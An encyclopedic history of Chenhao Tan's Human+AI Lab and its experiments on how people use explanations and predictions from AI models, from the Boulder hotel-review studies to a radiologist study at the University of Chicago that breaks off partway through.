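# The Chicago Human+AI Lab: its history and people under Chenhao Tan

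## Chenhao Tan's early work and the group in Boulder, to 2020

Chenhao Tan directs the Chicago Human+AI Lab, a computer science research group at the University of Chicago. He is an associate professor in the Department of Computer Science and, according to the UChicago Data Science Institute's *Chenhao Tan* page, at the institute. The lab's stated goal is to build "the best AI for humans". It studies how people and AI models can work together, paying particular attention to explanations, and builds models that find useful patterns in data. The lab abbreviates its name to CHAI, as does the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, a separate organisation.

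Much of the lab's work concerns human-AI decision making, where a person makes the final decision after seeing a prediction or other help from an AI model. For example, a person might have to decide whether a hotel review was written by a real guest or by someone who never stayed there, after a model labels it "deceptive". An explanation is information shown with the prediction to indicate why the model made it, such as the most influential words highlighted in colour or a few similar past reviews. Overreliance means following the model's prediction when it is wrong. Complementary performance means that the person and the model together judge more reviews correctly than either does alone.

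Complementary performance is hard to achieve. Suppose the model is right on 87 reviews out of 100. Someone who always agrees with it also scores 87. To do better, they have to overrule the model on more of the 13 reviews it gets wrong than of the 87 it gets right.

### From Tsinghua to Boulder

Tan earned bachelor's degrees in computer science and economics at Tsinghua University in Beijing. He probably graduated around 2010, the year the University of Chicago lists for his Tsinghua prize for best undergraduate thesis. He finished a PhD in computer science at Cornell in 2016 with the dissertation *Computational Approaches to Understanding Human Behavior from Online Social Interactions*. Noah's ARK, Noah Smith's language-processing group at the University of Washington, lists him as a postdoc for 2016–17. CU Engineering (2017) announced that he would join the University of Colorado Boulder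 as an assistant professor of computer science that fall. He moved to the University of Chicago in January 2021, according to the university's *New Asst. Prof. Chenhao Tan Explores The Future of Human-Centered AI*.

At Cornell, Tan studied how wording affects other people. *Winning Arguments* (Tan, Niculae and colleagues, 2016) examines ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion with their reasons and invite others to argue against it. When a reply changes the poster's mind, the poster marks it with a delta sign. The forum provides unusually good data because the person being persuaded records whether an argument worked. Tan and his co-authors drew on more than 20,000 discussions. They paired similar replies to the same post, one successful and one not, and trained a model to pick the successful one. The model was 65.1% accurate on fresh data when it used features that compared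 the reply's language with the original post's, against 59.6% for a baseline. The most predictive single cue was that the reply used different words from the post. Tan and colleagues don't claim that these correlations are causal.

They also tried to predict from a post alone whether its writer could be persuaded at all. In a pilot, people did no better than chance, and the model did only slightly better, scoring 0.54 on a measure where 0.5 is chance. Later work in Boulder returned to this setup, in which people judge a text no better than chance but a machine might pick up something they miss, with a much stronger model.

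According to his University of Chicago profile, Tan shifted from online language to AI during his Washington and Boulder years. One early product was a "machine-in-the-loop" writing system, which Elizabeth Clark, Anne Spencer Ross, Tan, Yangfeng Ji and Noah Smith described in a 2018 paper. The system suggested words or sentences based on what the writer had already written, while the writer stayed in charge. The term reverses the more common "human in the loop", in which the machine does the work and people check or correct it.

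The Boulder group seems to have had no name, and its papers name only the university. CU Boulder's *Chenhao Tan* page lists deception detection, AI help for writers and a course on human-centered machine learning among his activities. The university also lists him as a former fellow of its Institute of Cognitive Science.

Records of the group's membership are incomplete. The clearest case is Vivian Lai, who came with a 2015 bachelor's degree from Singapore Management University and completed a master's in Boulder in 2018. In her dissertation, *Empowering Humans in Human-AI Decision Making*, Lai (2022) thanks Tan as her advisor "over the past six years". Tan had not yet arrived in Boulder six years before 2022, so the figure is probably approximate. Lai also names Han Liu among her lab mates, and Liu gave Colorado as his affiliation on a 2020 paper, years before his own dissertation. The other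 lab mates she thanks include people from both Boulder and Chicago. Brian Lubars, who worked with Tan on the delegation study described below, gave Boulder as his affiliation. The Chicago Human+AI Lab also lists 2019 papers that Tan wrote with David Atkinson, Kumar Bhargav Srinivasan and Jon Cai, who may well have been members, though co-authorship alone doesn't establish that. The same list includes a paper with Kelvin Luu and Noah Smith, which looks more like a continuation of Tan's Washington year.

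### Hotel reviews with a model's help

In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), Lai and Tan asked how much help a model has to give before people get better at a task, and how much of the decision people still make themselves at that point. They presented the work at a conference in Atlanta in January 2019.

Myle Ott and colleagues had put together 800 genuine TripAdvisor reviews of 20 Chicago hotels and 800 fake ones, which paid workers wrote about imagined stays. Lai and Tan used 80% of these reviews to train a linear support vector machine (SVM), a simple classifier that gives each word a weight towards "genuine" or "deceptive" and adds up the weights. It classified 87% of the remaining 320 reviews correctly.

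They recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person practised on three reviews and then labelled 20. The main experiment had 720 participants, split into nine groups of 80 that differed in the help they got. One group got no help. Three groups got explanations without the prediction. One of these saw ten important words highlighted in a single colour, another saw the same words in a heatmap with darker shades for heavier weights, and the third saw two similar reviews, one genuine and one deceptive. The highlights did not show whether a word suggested a genuine or a deceptive review, because that would have revealed the prediction. The other five groups saw the prediction, either alone or with similar reviews, a heatmap, a heatmap of randomly chosen words, or a statement that the model was about 87% accurate.

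| What the participant saw | Reviews labelled correctly |
|---|---|
| The review only | 51.1% |
| Prediction | 61.9% |
| Prediction and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
| Prediction and heatmap | 72.5% |
| Prediction and statement of 87% accuracy | 74.6% |
| *Model alone* | *87.0%* |

On their own, people did about as well as chance. Explanations without the model's prediction helped slightly, though the improvement from showing similar reviews was not statistically significant. Showing the prediction helped much more, and adding a heatmap to it helped nearly as much as telling people that the model was good.

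None of the groups came close to complementary performance. A participant who skipped the reviews and copied the model's answer every time would have scored about 87%, well above any of them. The accuracy figures are also hard to interpret, because when the model is so much better than the person, anything that nudges the person towards agreeing with it will raise accuracy, whether or not the person has understood anything.

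People who saw the real heatmap followed the model's prediction 78.7% of the time. People who saw randomly highlighted words followed it 73.4% of the time, still significantly more than people who saw the prediction alone. Part of the heatmap's effect therefore came from the presence of coloured words, regardless of which words were coloured.

A further test, in which Lai and Tan misstated the model's accuracy, had more worrying results. Participants who were told that the model was right 50% of the time, no better than chance for a two-way choice, still outperformed those told nothing about its accuracy, because they followed it more. The effect disappeared when Lai and Tan added that this meant "correct 5 out of 10 times". There was only weak evidence that participants could tell when to overrule the model. They followed correct predictions more often than incorrect ones in all five versions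 that showed a prediction, but the difference was significant in only two.

### Which tasks people would hand over

Lai and Tan gave legal and ethical reasons for letting a person decide even if the model scores 87% and the person with the model scores 75%. For instance, they argued that a government should not be able to automatically block what people write. In *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, Lubars and Tan (2019) surveyed ordinary people on whether they want to keep such decisions, asking about 100 tasks from cancer diagnosis to reading bedtime stories.

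They expected four factors to matter:

- **Motivation:** whether the person enjoys the task, wants to master it, or finds it valuable.
- **Difficulty:** the effort, expertise, creativity and social skill it takes, and confidence that a person can do it.
- **Risk:** who is accountable, how uncertain the situation is, and how bad a failure would be.
- **Trust:** whether the AI is able to do the task and acts in the person's interests, and whether it needs to explain itself.

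Each respondent rated one task on these points and then chose one of four arrangements, scored from 1 to 4: the human alone, the human leading with AI help, the AI leading with human help, or the AI alone. One version of the survey asked about doing the task oneself and covered all four factors. The other asked about having someone else, such as a doctor, do it, and omitted motivation. Lubars and Tan kept 992 responses, about five per task in each version.

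Respondents most often chose to have the human lead and the AI help. On average, they did not prefer full automation for any of the 100 tasks. For example, explaining a cancer diagnosis to a patient averaged 1.4, and scheduling an important business meeting averaged 3.0.

Trust correlated most strongly with these preferences. The correlation between belief in the machine's ability and willingness to delegate was 0.52 in the personal version and 0.59 in the other, and belief that the machine shares one's values correlated nearly as strongly. People preferred to keep tasks that need social skills or creativity. Risk and motivation showed no significant correlation after Lubars and Tan corrected for the number of tests.

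People's wish for an explanation also had no clear relation to how much of a task they would hand over, which was slightly awkward for a group putting so much work into explanations. They did want explanations more for risky tasks.

The averages for single tasks are rough because each rests on about five answers and respondents agreed with each other very little (0.06 in the personal version and 0.17 in the other, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement). "Breaking up with your romantic partner" was among the most contentious tasks. The general reluctance to hand over control is a firmer finding because it draws on all the responses, though it describes what American Mechanical Turk workers thought in 2019. Lubars and Tan expected opinions to change as machines improved.

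### Tutorials built from the model

Lai and Tan guessed that highlights alone did so little in their first experiment because nobody had taught the participants what the highlights meant. In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) tried giving people a short course beforehand. The title refers to an oddity in the data, where the word "Chicago" is a strong sign of a fake review. People who invent a stay tend to name the city, while real guests mention specific places. Without that explanation, a red highlight on "Chicago" is hard to understand.

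One tutorial listed guidelines from earlier research papers, such as that genuine reviews use more concrete and spatial language. Three others each used ten reviews from the training data. Participants labelled each review, then saw the true label, the model's prediction and the highlighted words. Lai and her co-authors chose the reviews for one of these tutorials at random. For another they used SP-LIME, an existing method that picks examples to cover as many important words as possible. For the third they devised a method based on spaced repetition, which counts a word only if it appears in two examples at least three places apart, so that participants meet it again after a gap. A fifth tutorial combined the guidelines with the spaced examples.

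They first watched 16 engineering graduate students use the tutorials while thinking aloud. Many memorised which words indicated deception. One said, "My husband is deceptive, I is deceptive, Chicago is deceptive." All twelve students who had worked through selected examples were puzzled about why the highlighted words did or did not indicate deception.

Three experiments on Mechanical Turk followed, with 480 people in each. In the first, participants took a tutorial and then labelled 20 reviews without help, getting about 60% right. Every tutorial group did better than the group without one, but the difference was significant only for the guidelines and the random examples. No tutorial was significantly better than another, so selecting the examples carefully had no measurable benefit. Still, 90% of those who took the combined tutorial called it useful.

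In the second experiment, everyone took the combined tutorial and then got varying amounts of help while labelling. Highlights in one colour made no significant difference. Highlights in red for "deceptive" and green for "genuine" raised accuracy to about 70%, and adding the prediction, the guidelines and a statement of the model's accuracy brought no significant further gain. Lai and colleagues took this as good news for human agency, since people could do about as well with coloured words as with the model's answer. That seems too generous, because someone who counts red words against green ones is still following the model. The classifier just adds up word weights, so the colours largely reveal its answer, which is why Lai and Tan had left them out of the first study.

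One result hinted that people and the model could do better together. Of the 320 participants who got red and green highlights, 26 (8.1%) beat the model on the 20 reviews they each judged, compared with 2 of 480 in the first experiment. Some of the 26 were probably lucky, though, because 20 reviews is a short test.

The third experiment compared highlights from the SVM and from BERT, a deep learning model that was then among the best at language tasks. BERT was the more accurate classifier, at 90.9% against 86.3%, but its highlights helped people less, with or without a tutorial. A possible reason comes from an earlier paper by Lai, Jon Cai and Tan, which found that deep learning models gave less consistent explanations than simple models, and that different methods of extracting the important words gave very different lists. Tutorials raised people's accuracy with every kind of highlight,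 but even with both, people were right only around 70% of the time.

Lai and colleagues concluded that a tutorial also has to tell people why a word matters, perhaps by having them propose theories and check those against the model. Other groups had already reported similarly weak results. Weerts and colleagues, for example, had found that explanations did not help people predict whether someone earned more than $50,000.

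In his later research summary for the University of Chicago, Tan writes more bluntly that current methods of explaining AI predictions "fail to improve human-AI decision making". He attributes this to the lack of an account of how people interpret explanations, and reports substantial gains from explanations that fit human intuition, meaning what a person already believes about the task before seeing the AI's output. Both claims are the lab's judgement of its own work, but the negative one is easier to accept because it goes against what the group had hoped for in 2018 and agrees with the Boulder experiments. The models in those experiments are long out of date, and the percentages are little guide to how people would do with a current system that can answer questions about its prediction.

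## The move to Chicago and Vivian Lai's dissertation, 2021 to early 2023

Tan joined the University of Chicago in January 2021 as an assistant professor of computer science and data science. He also had an appointment at the Harris School of Public Policy, which included teaching in a master's programme in computational analysis and public policy. In a university profile published that year, he praised Chicago's strengths in economics, policy and other social sciences, and said he wanted to connect them with computer science.

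The lab's name varied at first. The 2021 profile gives it as the "Chicago AI Lab (CHAI)". That October, Liu, Lai and Tan thanked members of the Chicago Human+AI Lab, its current name, in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021). An undated student profile has a third version, the "Chicago Human-AI Interaction (CHAI) lab".

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) paid for part of the work. Liu and colleagues credited four of its grants (1837986, 2040989, 2125113 and 2125116), and later papers also credit a fifth (2126602). Tan also received an NSF CAREER award, a grant for early-career faculty, but the papers list grants only by number and don't identify it. In 2022 he won a Google Research Scholar award for work on making language models harder to trick by showing more clearly how they reach their outputs. In 2023 he was one of six Chicago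 faculty members to receive a Sloan Research Fellowship, according to the University of Chicago's *DSI Assistant Professor Chenhao Tan Receives Sloan Research Fellowship*.

### A group at two universities

Tan's students did not all move with him. On the October 2021 paper, Han Liu gave Chicago as his affiliation and Vivian Lai gave Boulder. They recruited their pilot participants through Boulder mailing lists, and Colorado's ethics board approved the experiments.

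Liu still listed Colorado as his affiliation in 2020, so he probably changed universities around the same time as Tan. He finished his doctorate in Chicago in August 2024. Chao-Chun (Joe) Hsu spent a year in Boulder before transferring, according to his University of Chicago profile. Before that, he had been a research assistant at Academia Sinica in Taiwan. In Chicago he worked on using language processing to help people make decisions based on large collections of text.

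It is harder to tell when Samuel Carton was a postdoc in the lab. In 2020 he published a study with Qiaozhu Mei and Paul Resnick, which found that highlighting important words did not help people notice when a model had misjudged whether a comment was toxic. Lai and Tan had been finding something similar with hotel reviews. By 2022 he had written a paper with Surya Kanoria and Tan on training models with the reasons people give for their answers. Lai thanks him for advice in her dissertation that year, and *Empowering Humans with Machines* (Liu, 2024) lists him among collaborators, fellow students and lab mates.

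Lai stayed in Boulder and received her doctorate there in 2022. Her dissertation lists James H. Martin as committee chair on the title page and as thesis director on the abstract page. Tan was an ordinary member of the committee, alongside Q. Vera Liao of Microsoft Research, Tamara Sumner and Tom Yeh. In the acknowledgements, however, Lai calls Tan her advisor and does not mention Martin. Most likely, Colorado needed one of its own professors to direct the degree formally after Tan had left.

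Most of the dissertation consists of the Boulder studies of hotel reviews and explanations. The last study is about what Lai calls conditional delegation, in which people decide in advance when to let a model act by itself, so they don't have to check every prediction. Her participants chose words that would serve as rules for when to trust a model that flags toxic comments.

The dissertations and university profiles do not record where Lai, Hsu or Carton went next.

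### Cases the model was not trained on

In most studies of human-AI decision making, including the hotel-review experiments, people with a model's help still did worse than the model alone. Liu and colleagues suspected that this was partly due to the usual way of testing. Researchers typically split a dataset at random, train the model on one part, and test both the model and the people it helps on the rest. The test cases then closely resemble the training cases, which is when a model performs best.

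In use, a model is often applied to out-of-distribution examples, which differ systematically from its training data, and it tends to make more mistakes on them. Liu and colleagues expected people to be better at spotting these mistakes, because a person can notice when a pattern the model relies on no longer makes sense. People have little opportunity to do this when the training and test examples come from a random split of the same data.

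To test this, they took three datasets and trained a model on only part of the range in each:

- ICPSR has records of 40,551 US defendants released before trial. The task is to predict whether a defendant was rearrested or failed to appear in court. The model learned from defendants aged 25 or over, so younger ones were out-of-distribution.
- COMPAS has records of 7,214 defendants, and the task is to predict whether they reoffended within two years. Here the model learned from those aged 26 or over.
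- BIOS has 205,360 short biographies from the web. The task is to tell whether the person is a psychologist, physician, surgeon, teacher or professor. The model learned from biographies of at least 281 characters.

The models were again linear SVMs. Each Mechanical Turk participant studied a few training examples, then judged ten in-distribution and ten out-of-distribution cases. The table compares how people did without help with how the model did on the same cases.

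| Task | People, in-distribution | Model, in-distribution | People, out-of-distribution | Model, out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICPSR | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| COMPAS | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| BIOS | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

Liu and colleagues assigned 216 people to each of six conditions, or 1,296 per task. One group got no help. The others saw explanations while studying the training examples, and some of them also got explanations and the model's prediction while judging the test cases. Static explanations coloured the words or facts that counted for or against the prediction, and interactive ones also let people make changes, such as altering a defendant's age or deleting a word from a biography, to see whether the prediction changed.

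On in-distribution cases, people did significantly worse than the model in every condition and every task. On out-of-distribution cases, the gap was smaller in nearly all of these comparisons, as Liu and colleagues had predicted. But people still did much worse than the model on biographies and only roughly matched it on the two crime datasets.

The gap narrowed for different reasons with defendants and biographies. People were less likely to follow the model's mistakes on out-of-distribution defendants, as Liu and colleagues had hoped, and this was clearest in ICPSR. With out-of-distribution biographies, people were more likely to accept the model's correct answers. Those biographies were shorter, which may have made people less confident about overruling the model.

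The tie was at about 55%, barely better than chance. People working alone also did worse on the younger defendants, so the gap in ICPSR closed because the model's accuracy fell further than theirs. The model's drop was large partly because Liu and colleagues picked the age and length cut-offs that produced the largest drop, and then picked the random sample that did the same. This is a reasonable way to test whether people behave differently when a model performs poorly, but it doesn't show how much a model's accuracy usually falls.

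Gagan Bansal and colleagues, who had achieved complementary performance on product reviews and law school admission questions, thought it was most likely when people and the model are about equally good. Liu and colleagues concluded that being equally good is not enough, because complementary performance didn't occur in the crime datasets even though people and the model were about equally good there, at least on out-of-distribution cases. They acknowledged that judges might do better than their participants, who had no experience of such decisions.

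### Explanations people could experiment with

Interactive explanations did not make people more accurate than static ones in any of the three tasks, nor did they reduce overreliance. But in both crime datasets, participants who had interactive explanations while judging cases were significantly more likely to call the help useful than those who had static ones.

Liu and colleagues had watched 15 people use an early version over Zoom, and their observations suggest some reasons. Some participants ignored the interactive controls unless prompted, while others played with them at length. One participant, P12, said, "I know how it works, but I don't know what I should do." People also struggled with patterns they didn't expect. In ICPSR, the model treated a violent offence as a sign that the defendant would comply with the terms of release. This might be because breaking those terms has more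 serious consequences for such defendants, but participants tended to assume that the model had the relationship backwards.

The more worrying finding was about which facts people said had influenced them most. In COMPAS, those with interactive explanations were more likely to name race and sex. In ICPSR, they were more likely to name age and the type of offence, and less likely to name prior convictions, which were among the best predictors. Liu and colleagues warned that interactive explanations might reinforce existing biases. They presented the finding as exploratory, and it relies on people knowing what influenced them. Race was also one of the three facts most strongly correlated with the outcome in COMPAS, so some participants may simply have learned a pattern in the data.

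### A survey of more than 100 papers

By 2021 many groups were running experiments like these, with different tasks, models and questionnaires, and it was hard to tell why their results differed. In *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021), Lai, Chen and colleagues set out to compare how researchers design them. Chacha Chen was a doctoral student in Chicago, and the other authors were Liao, Alison Smith-Renner of the company Dataminr, and Tan. The team searched conference proceedings from 2018 to 2021 and followed up references. They report a total of over 100 papers in the abstract, but just over 80 in their description of the selection.

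They sorted researchers' choices into three parts. The first is the decision task, which can vary in how much is at stake, how much expertise it needs and how subjective it is. They also distinguished between tasks where AI emulates people and tasks where it discovers something. Recognising a horse in a photo is an emulation task, because people's own judgement defines the right answer. Predicting whether a defendant will reoffend is a discovery task, because the answer depends on events that haven't happened yet. In discovery tasks, a model may find patterns that people have missed, so people have more to gain from its help.

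The second part is the model and the help it gives, which can be a prediction, information about that prediction (such as the model's confidence or the most important words), or information about the model as a whole (such as its overall accuracy). This part also includes how people work with the system, such as whether they must give their own answer before seeing the model's.

The third part is what researchers measure. Some measures concern the decision, such as accuracy, speed and how demanding people found the task. Others concern people's view of the AI, including whether they understand it, trust it and think it is fair.

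Lai and colleagues found problems in all three parts. Researchers often chose a task because a dataset was available. Many studied reoffending, for which the COMPAS dataset is easy to obtain, but few studied hiring, despite public concern about the use of AI in hiring. Experts seldom took part, even when the task called for expertise. Simple models were more common than deep learning. Most experiments asked participants to make a series of isolated decisions, which reveals little about how someone would work with a system over months. Many researchers wrote their own survey questions and didn't publish them, so others could not repeat the study. Some also treated trust and reliance as the same thing, although a person short of time might follow a model they distrust.

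The lab's own experiments had several of these weaknesses. Liu and colleagues had used COMPAS, linear models and Mechanical Turk workers a few months earlier. Lai and colleagues compared the studies' designs but did not combine their results, so the survey is more useful as a checklist than as a guide to which kinds of help work. A version of *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* with a new subtitle came out at a Chicago conference in 2023.

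### Letting people choose what an explanation shows

Liao, then at Microsoft Research, also worked with the lab on its next attempt to improve explanations. In her dissertation, Lai names Liao as one of three collaborators who mentored her. In 2020 Liao had co-written a study with Bhavya Ghai and others in which people criticised a model's explanations while labelling data for it. *Selective Explanations* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used similar criticism to decide which parts of an explanation to show. Lai and Yiming Zhang, who was in Chicago, contributed equally, and the other authors were Liao, Chacha Chen and Tan.

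They started from the observation that people explaining something rarely give every reason, but pick the ones the listener will find relevant. A model's explanation usually isn't selected this way. In a film review, it might highlight "masterpiece", which makes sense as a sign of praise, but also "this" or "to", which happened to affect the calculation.

The task was to judge whether a film review was positive or negative. Lai and colleagues trained a BERT model on only 200 reviews so that it would make a reasonable number of mistakes, and it was right 85.2% of the time. For each prediction, they highlighted the ten most influential words. They then asked people which words seemed relevant in ten sample reviews, and used the answers to train a second, much simpler model to predict which words people would find relevant in new reviews. They kept the highlights on those words and greyed out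 the others instead of deleting them, which kept some record of what the BERT model had used.

In the first experiment, 118 people each judged 20 reviews. One group saw the full explanations. The other two saw explanations filtered by their own answers: one group wrote down relevant words, and the other agreed or disagreed with words the model had highlighted. Those who responded to the model's highlights approved an average of 51.9 different words, while those who wrote their own came up with 11.1, mostly words of praise. Both groups found the AI more useful, but also more mentally demanding, than the group with full explanations did.

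Neither kind of filtering significantly improved accuracy or reduced overreliance. Lai and colleagues noticed that the mistakes were concentrated in two of the 20 reviews, which everyone had seen, and suspected that they had chosen an unrepresentative set.

The second experiment had 161 participants and did not ask them for any input. The filter used the majority view of the people who had reacted to the model's highlights in the first experiment. Half the participants judged the same 20 reviews as before, and the other half got a random selection, with these results:

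| Random reviews | Full explanations | Selective explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews judged correctly | 74.6% | 81.8% |
| Wrong predictions followed | 44.4% | 31.5% |

Both differences were statistically significant. A likely reason for them is that the filter removed more of the misleading highlights. When the model was wrong, the share of highlighted words that pointed to the right answer rose from 35.9% to 43.5%. This fits a theory Chen had been developing with Tan and others, in which people detect a model's mistakes by comparing its reasons with their own intuition.

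It was the lab's most encouraging result with explanations up to that point, but it comes from about 80 people. Among people who judged the original 20 reviews, selective explanations again made no significant difference, and accuracy was slightly lower with them. The original set may well have been unusual, as Lai and colleagues argue, but the benefit clearly depends on which reviews people see.

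The improvement would also be smaller in ordinary use. Lai and colleagues chose reviews so that the model was wrong on half of them, when it is normally wrong on about 15%. If people responded to right and wrong predictions as they did in the study, but saw them in the normal proportions, their accuracy would be about 88% with full explanations and 91% with selective ones.

Both figures are above the model's 85.2%, but they don't establish complementary performance, because nobody in either experiment judged the reviews without the model. All the participants had English as their first language and might have done just as well alone. Lai and colleagues had advised against emulation tasks in their survey because people are less likely to need help with them, and judging whether a review is positive is close to such a task.

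## Studies of human intuition and the first Chicago doctorates, 2022 to 2025

The results with selective explanations fitted a formal theory of human intuition that Chen, Feng and colleagues had set out the year before in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (2022). Chacha Chen and Shi Feng, a postdoc in the lab, contributed equally to the paper, which they wrote with Tan and Amit Sharma of Microsoft Research.

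### What people can learn from an explanation

Researchers often hope that explanations will help people understand a model, but they mean different things by understanding. Chen and colleagues reviewed 32 papers that tried to measure it, and found that every measure concerned one of three things:

- The task decision boundary is the true dividing line between the possible answers, such as between genuine and deceptive hotel reviews.
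- The model decision boundary is where the model draws that line. Someone who knows it can predict how the model will label a new review.
- Model error is where the two boundaries differ, so that the model gives the wrong answer. Someone who understands it knows when to overrule the model.

For a case x, f(x) is the true answer, g(x) is the model's prediction, and the model error z(x) is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match.

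Chen and colleagues argued that an explanation can teach people about g, but not about f or z unless they have some relevant intuition of their own. Most methods compute an explanation from g alone, for example by estimating how much each word contributed to the model's output. Such an explanation can help people guess a prediction they can't see. Once they have seen it, they only need to know whether it is right, and the explanation contains no evidence about f beyond what g provides. Chen and colleagues also assumed that g(x) is the model's best guess, so the explanation contains no better answer. Someone who knows nothing about the task can therefore do no better than copy the model, which rules out complementary performance.

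Their example is an alien who has to sort texts by topic but doesn't understand human language. If the model labels an article as sports and highlights "basketball", the alien can learn that the model associates that string of characters with that label, but can't tell whether the association makes sense.

The argument matters for discovery tasks, since in emulation tasks people can spot a wrong prediction without an explanation.

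A model's confidence is hard to fit into the theory. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time when it is confident and 60% of the time when it isn't. Even the alien could learn which predictions are less reliable. But it should still follow all of them, because in a two-way choice, the opposite of a less reliable prediction would be right only 40% of the time. Calculating those percentages also requires knowing some true answers. Chen and colleagues recommend adding this sort of information to explanations, such as how accurate the model is when "Chicago" is an important word.

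People can contribute two kinds of intuition. One is about relevance, or whether the model should use a fact at all, such as a defendant's race. The other is about mechanism, or whether the fact affects the prediction in the right direction. If a model treats more education as a sign that someone will reoffend, a person may suspect a mistake. Such intuitions help only if they are correct, and participants in the lab's earlier studies had sometimes distrusted patterns that the model had learned from real data. An explanation can also give people a new intuition, for instance if they see "Chicago" highlighted and work out why it suggests a fake review.

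### An experiment with invented predictions

To test the role of intuition, Chen and colleagues recruited 242 people on Prolific, a website for finding study participants. They asked each participant to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, given that person's age and education. For 136 participants, the two facts had their normal names. The other 106 saw them labeled only as "feature A" and "feature B", which removed most of the intuition they could use. Chen and colleagues wrote the model's predictions and explanations themselves, rather than using a real model, so that they could control how well these matched people's intuition.

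Each participant judged eight profiles, half of people in their mid-twenties with a master's degree and half of people in their late forties with only a middle-school education. Participants who saw the unnamed features agreed with the predictions 70.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the other participants.

Chen and colleagues concluded that people rely on a model more when they lack intuition. But half of the predictions were implausible by design, such as a low income for someone with a master's degree, and people who knew what the features meant rejected many of these. If more of the predictions had been plausible, the difference in reliance would probably have been smaller and might have reversed.

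A more informative comparison covers the 70 people who saw the normal names and had said beforehand that education matters more than age and that income rises with both. When the explanation highlighted education, they agreed with a plausible prediction 90.7% of the time. When it highlighted age instead, implying that being young leads to a high income, they agreed with the same prediction 83.6% of the time. The difference was statistically significant, so people took the explanation into account. But the prediction itself mattered much more, since they accepted only about a quarter of the implausible ones.

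Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment does not directly test their theorems. It measured agreement, not accuracy, because the invented profiles had no true incomes.

The authors did not record who did which part of the work. Sharma probably contributed to the proofs, because he specialises in causal inference and they use causal diagrams, in which arrows show what affects what. He had earlier worked with Tan and Ramaravind Mothilal on counterfactual explanations, which show how a case would have to change for a model to give a different prediction.

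### Choosing examples that look similar to people

The lab also tried to build human intuition into the model. Case-based decision support helps people decide by showing them similar past cases, as Lai and Tan had done with hotel reviews. For this to work, the cases the model selects as similar also have to seem similar to the person.

An image classifier converts each picture into a list of numbers, called a representation, and pictures with close representations count as similar. But a model trained only to tell butterflies from moths may place two photos close together even if they look quite different to a person. In *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support* (2023), Liu, Tian and colleagues trained a model on both the correct labels and people's judgments of similarity. The other authors were Chacha Chen, Feng, Tan and Yuxin Chen, a computer scientist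 at Chicago.

They collected triplet judgments, in which a person sees a reference picture and says which of two others is more like it. Eighty people made 4,000 judgments about butterflies and moths, and 100 people made 2,000 about chest X-rays. The model then learned by minimising a combination of two penalties:

$$\lambda\Big[-\sum \log p(y\mid x)\Big]+(1-\lambda)\Big[\sum \max\big(d(x^r,x^+)-d(x^r,x^-)+1,\;0\big)\Big]$$

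The first penalty is for classification, where p(y|x) is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. The second is for similarity, where d is the distance between two representations, xʳ is the reference picture, x⁺ is the picture the person chose and x⁻ is the other. The setting λ determines how much each penalty counts, and it was 0.5 in the main experiments, which weights them equally.

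Suppose someone thinks photo A looks more like a certain moth than photo B does, but the model puts A at a distance of 3.0 from the moth and B at 2.4. The similarity penalty is 3.0 − 2.4 + 1 = 1.6. If the model also gives the moth's correct label a probability of 0.8, the classification penalty is −log 0.8, or about 0.22, and the total is 0.5 × 0.22 + 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.91. If training then moves A to 2.0 and B to 2.7, the order is right, but a similarity penalty of 0.3 remains because B has to be at least 1 further away than A. At distances of 1.5 and 2.8, the similarity penalty is zero and this judgment no longer affects training.

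Liu and colleagues first tried the method on pictures of invented insects, with a simulated person making the judgments. To check that the model was learning about perception and not just getting the labels a second time, they replaced the person's judgments in one comparison with a rule that any two insects of the same class are more alike than two of different classes. With examples from the model trained on this rule, the simulated person was right 72.3% of the time, compared with 89.7% for an ordinary classifier. When they used only judgments in which both candidates belonged to the same class, which contain no information about the labels, accuracy was 96.0%. This is good evidence that the similarity judgments caused the improvement, at least for a simulated person who judges consistently.

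They then tested real people, again on Prolific, with 30 participants in each condition of the butterfly experiment and a similar design for the X-rays. Participants saw a picture and one example from each class, but not the model's prediction. The neutral version used the closest example from each class. The persuasive version paired the closest example from the class the model predicted with the furthest example from the other class, which steered people towards the model's answer. Liu and colleagues included the persuasive version only to evaluate the representations, and warned that using it in practice could cause overreliance.

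| How the examples were chosen | Butterflies and moths | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 77.5% | 65.9% |
| Ordinary model, neutral | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| Model with human judgments, neutral | 95.3% | 79.1% |
| Ordinary model, persuasive | 79.5% | 77.0% |
| Model with human judgments, persuasive | 97.8% | 90.0% |

These are some of the largest improvements in any of the lab's experiments. The ordinary models classified 97.5% of the butterflies and moths and 97.3% of the X-rays correctly on their own, but the examples they chose were worse than random ones for butterflies and no better for X-rays. An accurate model can therefore still choose unhelpful examples. The X-ray participants, who had no medical training, were still much less accurate than the model alone, so they remained far from complementary performance.

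Why the method worked so well is less clear. When Liu and colleagues asked people to directly compare the two models' examples from the same class, participants preferred the new model's choice only 53.2% of the time for butterflies and moths, and 51.6% for X-rays, which was not significantly different from chance. Such a small preference can hardly explain a 35-percentage-point rise in accuracy. The examples from the other class may have made more difference, but Liu and colleagues reported no such comparison with real people.

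### Radiologists and prostate scans

Nearly all of the lab's earlier participants had been members of the public. In *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the lab studied specialists instead. The team included Aytekin Oto, Aritrick Chatterjee and others on the medical side of the University of Chicago, as well as Benjamin Mervak of the University of Michigan and Jiamin Yang of the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago.

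Eight practising radiologists took part, four from the United States, three from Turkey and one from Italy. They looked for clinically significant prostate cancer in MRI scans, a task on which even experienced radiologists often disagree. Chen and colleagues trained an existing type of image model, nnU-Net, on 1,211 cases from a public dataset. Biopsies had established the correct diagnosis for every test case.

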